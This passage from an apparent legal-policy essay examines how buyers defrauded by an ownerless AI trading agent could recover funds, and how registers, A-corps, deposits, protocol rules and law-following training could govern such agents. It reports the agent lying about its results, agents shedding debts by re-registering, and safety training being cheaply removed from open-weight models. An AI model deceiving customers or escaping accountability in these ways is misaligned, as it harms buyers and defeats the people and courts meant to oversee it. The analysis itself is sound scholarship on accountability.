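Recognition is therefore most valuable if somebody identifies the releaser. The buyers could then enforce the judgment against her bank account and house, in whatever country those are, and staying silent would no longer protect her. Recognition can also reassure an issuer that the buyers are the right people to pay. It doesn't by itself help the buyers recover the ether, because a Finnish court has no more power over Ethereum than an English one.

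### What the buyers can recover

How much the buyers recover will probably depend on the sequence in which they act. Under English procedure, they are expected to send the court papers to the agent's wallet, but an agent that reads them could sell its stablecoins within seconds. The buyers should therefore ask a judge for an urgent order without notice to the agent, take it to the stablecoin issuer, and send the papers only after the issuer has frozen the coins.

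Private victims with $300,000 at stake can't count on the speed that Binance got. Tether and Circle acted within the hour in that case, but the theft exceeded $6 billion and had the attention of several governments. Such victims will usually need a court order or a police request, and the agent may keep trading while they wait. Support from the financial regulators in Germany, Britain and the United States would help, since the issuer has more reason to listen to them than to the victims.

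If the freeze works, the issuer still has to turn the frozen tokens into a payment. Tether, for example, can destroy tokens in a blocked wallet and issue the same number to a new address. It would want a court to say who is entitled to them. The $180,000 covers 60% of the claims, and if the buyers share it in proportion to their losses, the outcomes are these:

| Outcome | German buyers | English buyers | Texan buyers |
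|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer freezes the stablecoins in time | $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| The same, after $60,000 of joint legal costs | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| The agent swaps the stablecoins first | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Somebody identifies a releaser who can pay | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The $220,000 in ether stays in the wallet unless somebody obtains the private key, or the agent sends the ether to an exchange or a network like Arbitrum. Because the ledger is public, the buyers and anyone else with a claim can pay a tracing firm to watch the wallet for transfers.

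## Giving agents a governing law in advance

In the worked case, the buyers' lawyers have had to look for a governing law after the money disappeared. Lawmakers and programmers could instead attach one to an agent before its first sale. Most proposals for doing this need the cooperation of the person who releases the agent, and whoever released the agent in this case had good reason to refuse.

| Measure | Who must act | Law that results | Does it reach a releaser who refuses? |
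|---|---|---|---|
| A responsible person registered for each agent | Lawmakers, then the releaser | The law of that person's home | Only if hosts and exchanges turn unregistered agents away |
| A company or registered DAO | The releaser | The law of the place of registration | No |
| Limited legal status by statute | Lawmakers | The law of the state that grants it | Yes, but only as far as assets a court can seize |
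| A governing-law term | Whoever writes the contract or token | The law named in the term | No, unless a statute supplies a default |
| A deposit or insurance | Platforms or lawmakers, then the releaser | The law named in the deposit's or policy's terms | Only where a platform insists on it |
| A rule built into a protocol | The protocol's programmers | None directly | Only on that protocol |
| Training the model to obey the law | The model's developer | Whichever law the developer specifies | Until somebody removes the training |

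### A responsible person for every agent

States invented legal identity. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace it to the Qin dynasty, which gave its subjects surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript them. Companies now have to register with a state before they can use its courts. AI agents have no comparable register, and Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to make agents accountable.

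In one model, every agent that makes contracts has a registered person or company responsible for everything it does. This would restore the defendant's home as a connecting factor, which is missing when an agent has no owner. If the register had named someone in Lisbon, the buyers could have sued in Portugal, and a court would have known which law governed the business buyers' contracts.

The person in Lisbon might reply that she could not have foreseen the lie. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent. It also normally limits a principal's liability to acts she authorized or appeared to authorize. If her only instruction was to make a million dollars, it is hard to say what fell outside the agent's authority. Without a new liability rule, the buyers could therefore find her name and address in a register and still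 have no one who owes them money.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design for such a register. Each agent would be a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. Software would check every act against the agent's legal permissions, and withdrawing those permissions would work as a "legal kill switch". Blycha and colleagues want organisations to deal only with registered agents. A register is least likely to contain agents that can copy themselves, and they warn that unregistered agents of this kind may help to cause broad economic instability if governments move too slowly.

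An agent could also register and later start afresh. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, describe how an agent might keep its model, money and skills while dropping its debts and bad record, much as a dishonest trader closes one shell company and opens another. They would give each agent a "soulbound" (non-transferable) credential. That would stop an agent from buying another's good reputation, but it would not stop one from returning anonymously, and the buyers in the worked case were willing to pay an anonymous seller.

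If the person releasing an agent refuses to register it, a registration rule can be enforced only through the businesses the agent needs. Finland and Singapore could forbid hosts from serving unregistered agents, which would take away two of this agent's three machines. But an agent doesn't have to run on rented machines. Hu and Rong note that a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, can run a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, and no host would then check the register.

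### Companies that AIs run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that a name on a register is only half of what the law needs. "Thin" identity ties every act of an AI to a human, while "thick" identity distinguishes AIs from one another as lasting units with stable goals. Thick identity is difficult to establish for software that can copy, split and merge. If a thousand copies of an agent share a wallet and one of them lies, a court has to decide whether it is dealing with one wrongdoer or a thousand.

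Thick identity matters when people cannot fully control their agents, because the law then has to influence the agents directly. The threat of a penalty can only deter an agent that will still exist when the penalty is imposed.

Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its owners would provide the thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself, because the company would own the resources that its AIs need, giving the AIs in charge a strong incentive to share control only with others that have the same goals. Each A-corp would gradually become a coherent unit that responds to liability as an ordinary firm does. A legislature would be taking a risk by relying on this prediction about how future AIs will behave.

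The law of an A-corp's place of incorporation would settle its legal status. Hu and Rong object that the owners might be blamed for something they can't switch off. For victims who mainly want their money back, the larger weakness is that an A-corp might keep its money where only its agents have the private key. A judgment against the company would then be no easier to collect than one against the unknown releaser. A statute could fix this by requiring A-corps to keep enough money with a custodian to pay likely claims.

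An A-corp also needs an identified human owner, and an anonymous releaser is unlikely to come forward as one.

### DAO statutes, the COALA Model Law and a recognition treaty

Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. The founders must identify the smart contracts that run the DAO and appoint a local representative to accept court papers. In 2024 the state added a nonprofit form for DAOs with at least 100 members. Wyoming law then determines who acts for the organisation and who owes its debts. An agent without members can't use the nonprofit form, and a fraudster is unlikely to appoint a representative to accept court papers.

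Under the COALA Model Law, a DAO would become a legal person without registering, provided it met a list of technical conditions. COALA, a group of lawyers and researchers who work on blockchains, published the law in 2021 as a template for legislatures. The DAO's code must be public and tested, ordinary people must be able to read its rules and contact it, and it must offer a way to settle disputes. These conditions partly answer the objection to replacing registration with code, since creditors would at least know where to send a claim. An agent could be built to meet most of them, but the Model Law also requires at least one member at all times. The agent in the worked case would also fail several other conditions, since it published no rules and offered no way to settle disputes.

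Legal personality in one state is of limited use if other states ignore it. Guillaume and Riva have suggested a Hague convention under which states would recognise DAOs. The Hague convention on trusts is an encouraging precedent, because it led Switzerland, which had no trusts of its own, to recognise trusts governed by a law their founder chose. The 1956 Hague convention on recognising foreign companies is a less encouraging one, because it needed five ratifications to take effect and only three states ratified it.

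A DAO convention would still need a test for which DAOs qualify. It is hard to show that any state's law governs an unregistered DAO, and it would be even harder to show this for an agent with neither members nor a chosen law.

### Legal status without the releaser's consent

A legislature could let courts treat any agent that holds assets as a defendant, without requiring any paperwork first. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited version of this, in which victims could sue the agent and courts could fine it or order it to stop. The law could also require the agent to carry insurance or post a bond, without giving it anything like human rights. Hadfield and Koh's second model is similar, and they stress that the agent would need assets in its own name that a court can seize.

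This has a large advantage over registration because the releaser doesn't have to do anything. Under a German statute of this kind, the German buyers could get a judgment against the agent itself, which a court-appointed lawyer would represent. They could then ask the stablecoin issuer to pay them from the $180,000, but they still couldn't collect the $220,000 in ether.

Qu and colleagues worry that full personhood would become a liability shield. Someone could release an agent with $1,000 in its wallet, collect the profits and tell the victims to sue the agent. They would therefore keep liability for anyone who materially enables the agent or benefits from it, especially where required safeguards are missing. This answers most of the objection, because the agent becomes an additional debtor and nobody can avoid liability by blaming it.

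Political opposition is a harder obstacle. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested making sophisticated robots "electronic persons", and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have since passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah also has a DAO statute that borrows from the COALA Model Law, so software there can do much of the work of running an organisation that is a legal person, but the software cannot be a legal person itself.

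A legislature can make something liable without calling it a person. Spanish tax law, for instance, makes an inheritance that nobody has yet accepted liable for tax, although the inheritance is not a legal person. A similar rule could make an agent's wallet liable for the agent's frauds without settling the agent's status.

### A governing-law term

The smart contract in the worked case had no governing-law clause. If its author had added one choosing English law, that law would have governed the sales to all three groups under Rome I, although German consumers whom the seller had targeted would have kept the protection of German consumer law. English law would probably also have governed the business buyers' claims over the lie.

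If nobody runs the agent, there would be no seller even with the clause. A court would test the contract under English law and probably find that it has only one party. A clause in the sales contract also would not have settled who owns the ether, because UNIDROIT Principle 5 applies the law specified in the token itself or in the system that records it.

Blycha and colleagues propose a more flexible "legal context clause" that works while the agent is running. It brings in whatever legislation and court decisions apply to each act at the time, rather than naming one country. This suits an agent that sells in many countries, but someone has to keep the legal information current, and the clause is part of the same registration system that a fraudster would avoid.

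A dishonest releaser will leave the clause out or choose the law least helpful to victims. Legislatures could deal with the omission by amending their choice-of-law rules. For example, Rome I could provide that the law of the buyer's home applies when nobody can identify the seller's home. Courts may well reach that result already under the closest-connection test, but a clear rule would save buyers from having to argue for it. This is about the easiest reform available and requires nothing from the releaser, but it would not identify anyone to sue.

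### Deposits and insurance

Shipping law provides a model for requiring financial security from owners who are hard to find. Under an international convention on oil pollution, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance. Member states check for it when a ship enters their ports, whatever its flag, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The shipowner may be a company with no other assets, but the ship can't do much business without visiting a port.

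For an agent, the nearest equivalent to a port is a marketplace that brings it customers. Suppose a marketplace required each agent to keep a deposit with a company in London, and blocked any sale that would raise the agent's unsettled sales above its deposit. At least $100,000 in the wallet of the agent in the worked example did not come from the buyers. If the agent had deposited that $100,000, it could have had no more than $100,000 of unsettled sales at a time, and the deposit would have covered all of them. The deposit would protect buyers only while their sales counted as unsettled. If that period were 30 days and the buyers took three months to notice the lie, they would get nothing from the deposit.

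The company holding the deposit could promise each buyer that it will pay if an arbitrator finds fraud, and its terms could name English law as the governing law. That would solve several of the buyers' problems, because the company is a real party that has a home jurisdiction and holds the money.

Insurance is harder to arrange, since a policy needs a policyholder and an agent is not a person. Insurers also have to know what they are insuring. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report doubts that insurers could price AI risks well enough to make deployers more careful. Cyber insurance does not seem to have improved security much. A deposit avoids the pricing problem because the agent's own money is at stake.

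Both measures are weak in the worked example because the agent sold through its own smart contract, with no marketplace between it and the buyers. A legislature can require a deposit, but an anonymous releaser can easily ignore the requirement. The buyers would have been protected only if they had refused to deal with a seller who had no deposit.

### Rules built into protocols

Hu and Rong base their case for building limits into the technology on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate an existing activity and rules that define an activity. A speed limit is the first kind, and drivers can break it. The rules of chess are the second kind, so a player can't win by moving a rook diagonally because that doesn't count as a move in chess.

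They illustrate this with two draft standards for Ethereum. ERC-8004 creates registries for agents' identities, reputations and tested outputs. An agent that stays out of them cannot build a reputation there. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job, and a programmer can add a rule that blocks payments to agents with poor reputations.

If the buyers had paid through a system like ERC-8183, the agent would have received nothing until an evaluator checked its work. A competent evaluator might have compared the advertised results with the trades on the public ledger. But the evaluator could also have been another program that the releaser ran, so the buyers' protection depends largely on who chooses the evaluator. And neither standard applies to a seller who writes a different contract, which anyone on Ethereum can do.

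A protocol makes a payment succeed or fail, but it does not select any country's law, and a court may later have to decide whether the recipient can keep the money. But Hu and Rong point out that the people who build protocols and processors are fewer and easier to find than the people who release agents. A state can therefore apply its law to the builders. Agents may respond by moving to a more permissive network, which Hu and Rong accept is a serious risk.

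They set four conditions for using protocols in this way:

- **Legitimacy.** The people who decide what agents can do need some democratic authority for it. Votes by token holders are a poor source, because the rich have more votes and everybody else has none.
- **Contestability.** Others must be able to challenge and change a rule, through upgrades or expiry dates, for example.
- **Transparency.** The designers should explain the purposes and trade-offs of a rule in ordinary language as well as publishing the code.
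- **Non-domination.** No person or group should be able to use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency powers to take about $30 million from the Binance attacker's Arbitrum wallets. This helped the victims, and anyone could see the transactions. But token holders elect the council, and a person whose ether it took by mistake would have no vote and no clear right of appeal. A state could improve on this by giving such people a quick court hearing.

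### Agents that obey the law

The measures so far are meant to give other people some power over the agent. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) instead want developers to build agents that refuse to act illegally, even if the person running them orders it. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey their principals and break the law whenever that is advantageous. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal extends ordinary agency law, under which a human agent must follow the law whatever the principal says.

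The duty to make agents follow the law could fall on the people who develop, possess, deploy or use them. The agents would be "legal actors", with duties but no rights. At the 2025 workshop, some participants thought that treating agents as legal actors would distract from developers. Others doubted that anyone could fairly judge whether an agent had broken the law without giving it at least some rights, such as the right to a lawyer and an appeal. Neither objection is very strong for an ownerless agent, because the aim is to prevent the fraud and the victims may never get to trial.

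Many laws depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to establish for an AI. *Law-Following AI* suggests judging an agent only by its conduct. An agent would comply with a law against deceptive selling if it never made false or misleading statements while trying to obtain someone's property. The agent in the worked case broke that rule when it misstated its results.

### Whose law the agent should obey

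*Law-Following AI* leaves open which laws an agent should follow, though it puts the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law first. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists ways to choose a country, including where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. The deployer's home can't be used when the deployer is unknown, and the server test would have put the agent in the worked example under the laws of Finland, Singapore and an unknown country. The developer's home is known more often, but it has little to do with what an agent does years later. The remaining options are the law of the person affected, the strictest law that could apply, or a fixed home law that somebody programs into the agent.

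To compare them, suppose that only Germany requires a licence for the trading service and that the fixed law is Texas law. An agent with no legal personality cannot hold a licence, so it has to turn away customers whose purchases would require one. Consumers in Germany and England can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days, while Texans usually can't.

| Law the agent obeys | May it lie about its results? | Sales it must refuse | Consumers who can cancel |
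|---|---|---|---|
| Each buyer's own law | No | $150,000, to the German buyers | The English |
| The strictest of the three | No | All $300,000 | Nobody, as there are no sales |
| Texas law | No | None | Nobody |

All three places prohibit fraud, so the choice of law would not have changed whether the lie was allowed. The agent would have prevented the loss by following any of these prohibitions. The three places' laws differ on matters such as licences and cancellation, where countries have decided differently how far to protect their residents.

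The best general rule is to apply the law of the affected person's country. A court would usually apply that law to a tort claim, so the agent would be following the rules later used to judge it. *Law-Following AI* considers having agents predict what a court would decide, and the natural court to choose is one in the victim's home country. Finding out where the victim is can be difficult, because a wallet address does not reveal a country and customers can lie. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests using location data, user information and contract terms, and testing whether agents identify the right country in practice.

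An agent that follows a rule of obeying the strictest law doesn't need to work out where each customer is, but the rule only works for prohibitions. If one country requires a seller to keep customer records and another requires the seller to delete them, neither law is stricter in a useful sense. The rule would also let the most repressive government involved decide what the agent may say to people in other countries.

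A fixed home law is easy to program and test. But whoever releases the agent would choose that law, and could pick a lenient one, as shipowners do when they choose a flag. Courts would also ignore it where their own consumer protection law applies. A home law is better suited to the agent's internal affairs, such as who may recover its private key and where its money goes if it shuts down.

A sensible design would have every agent follow a small core of rules everywhere, such as those against fraud, theft and hacking, and otherwise follow the law of the place where the affected person is. If the agent could not tell where a customer was, it would ask, and it would refuse the sale if it got no credible answer.

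Some laws should not be obeyed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* gives laws supporting genocide and slavery as clear cases, and suggests universal human rights as a possible standard for other cases. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that an agent that rigorously obeyed an autocracy's laws could become a tool of repression. An ownerless agent makes this problem worse because no deployer can step in when it applies an unjust law, but it also helps that no official can order the agent to start applying one.

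### Removing the training from open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a leading open-weight model, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Hu and Rong cite a survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that standard safeguards for closed models, such as filters and central monitoring, are not reliable once the weights are public. Someone releasing an agent may not need to retrain the model, since changing the instructions and tools around it can turn it into a very different agent within hours.

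One reply is to make the training harder to remove. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on biological threats out of a model's training data, and the model resisted extensive later attempts to teach it the subject. Filtering works for specialist knowledge but would not work for fraud, because lying takes no special expertise and nearly everything people write teaches a model how to persuade.

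Another option is to shut out agents that cannot show that they follow the law. *Law-Following AI* suggests that government agents could refuse to deal with them, that chips could be designed not to run them, and that people could cancel disadvantageous contracts these agents induced them to make. Remote attestation could help, since a sealed processor can prove that it is running an unaltered model, but the proof would have to cover the agent's instructions as well as its weights. Restrictions on new chips would also leave the old ones in use. The right to cancel would have added little for the buyers, because they can probably cancel for fraud already and have nobody to ask for a refund.

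The best reply is that many releasers have no wish to remove the training. Somebody who launches an agent as an experiment, or to earn a little money, may never think about it. Qu and colleagues expect some agents that start out harmless to drift into crime because it pays better, and they think alignment can reduce that risk but not eliminate it. The training may be most useful when one agent starts another, because there may be no person present who wants to remove it. Even then, its effect could fade over several generations if dishonest agents earn more and so make more copies of themselves.

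Nobody knows whether the releaser in the worked case told the agent to lie. If the releaser did, they would also have removed any training that got in the way. If the releaser only told the agent to make money and it lied without being told to, training it to obey the law might have prevented the buyers' $300,000 loss.
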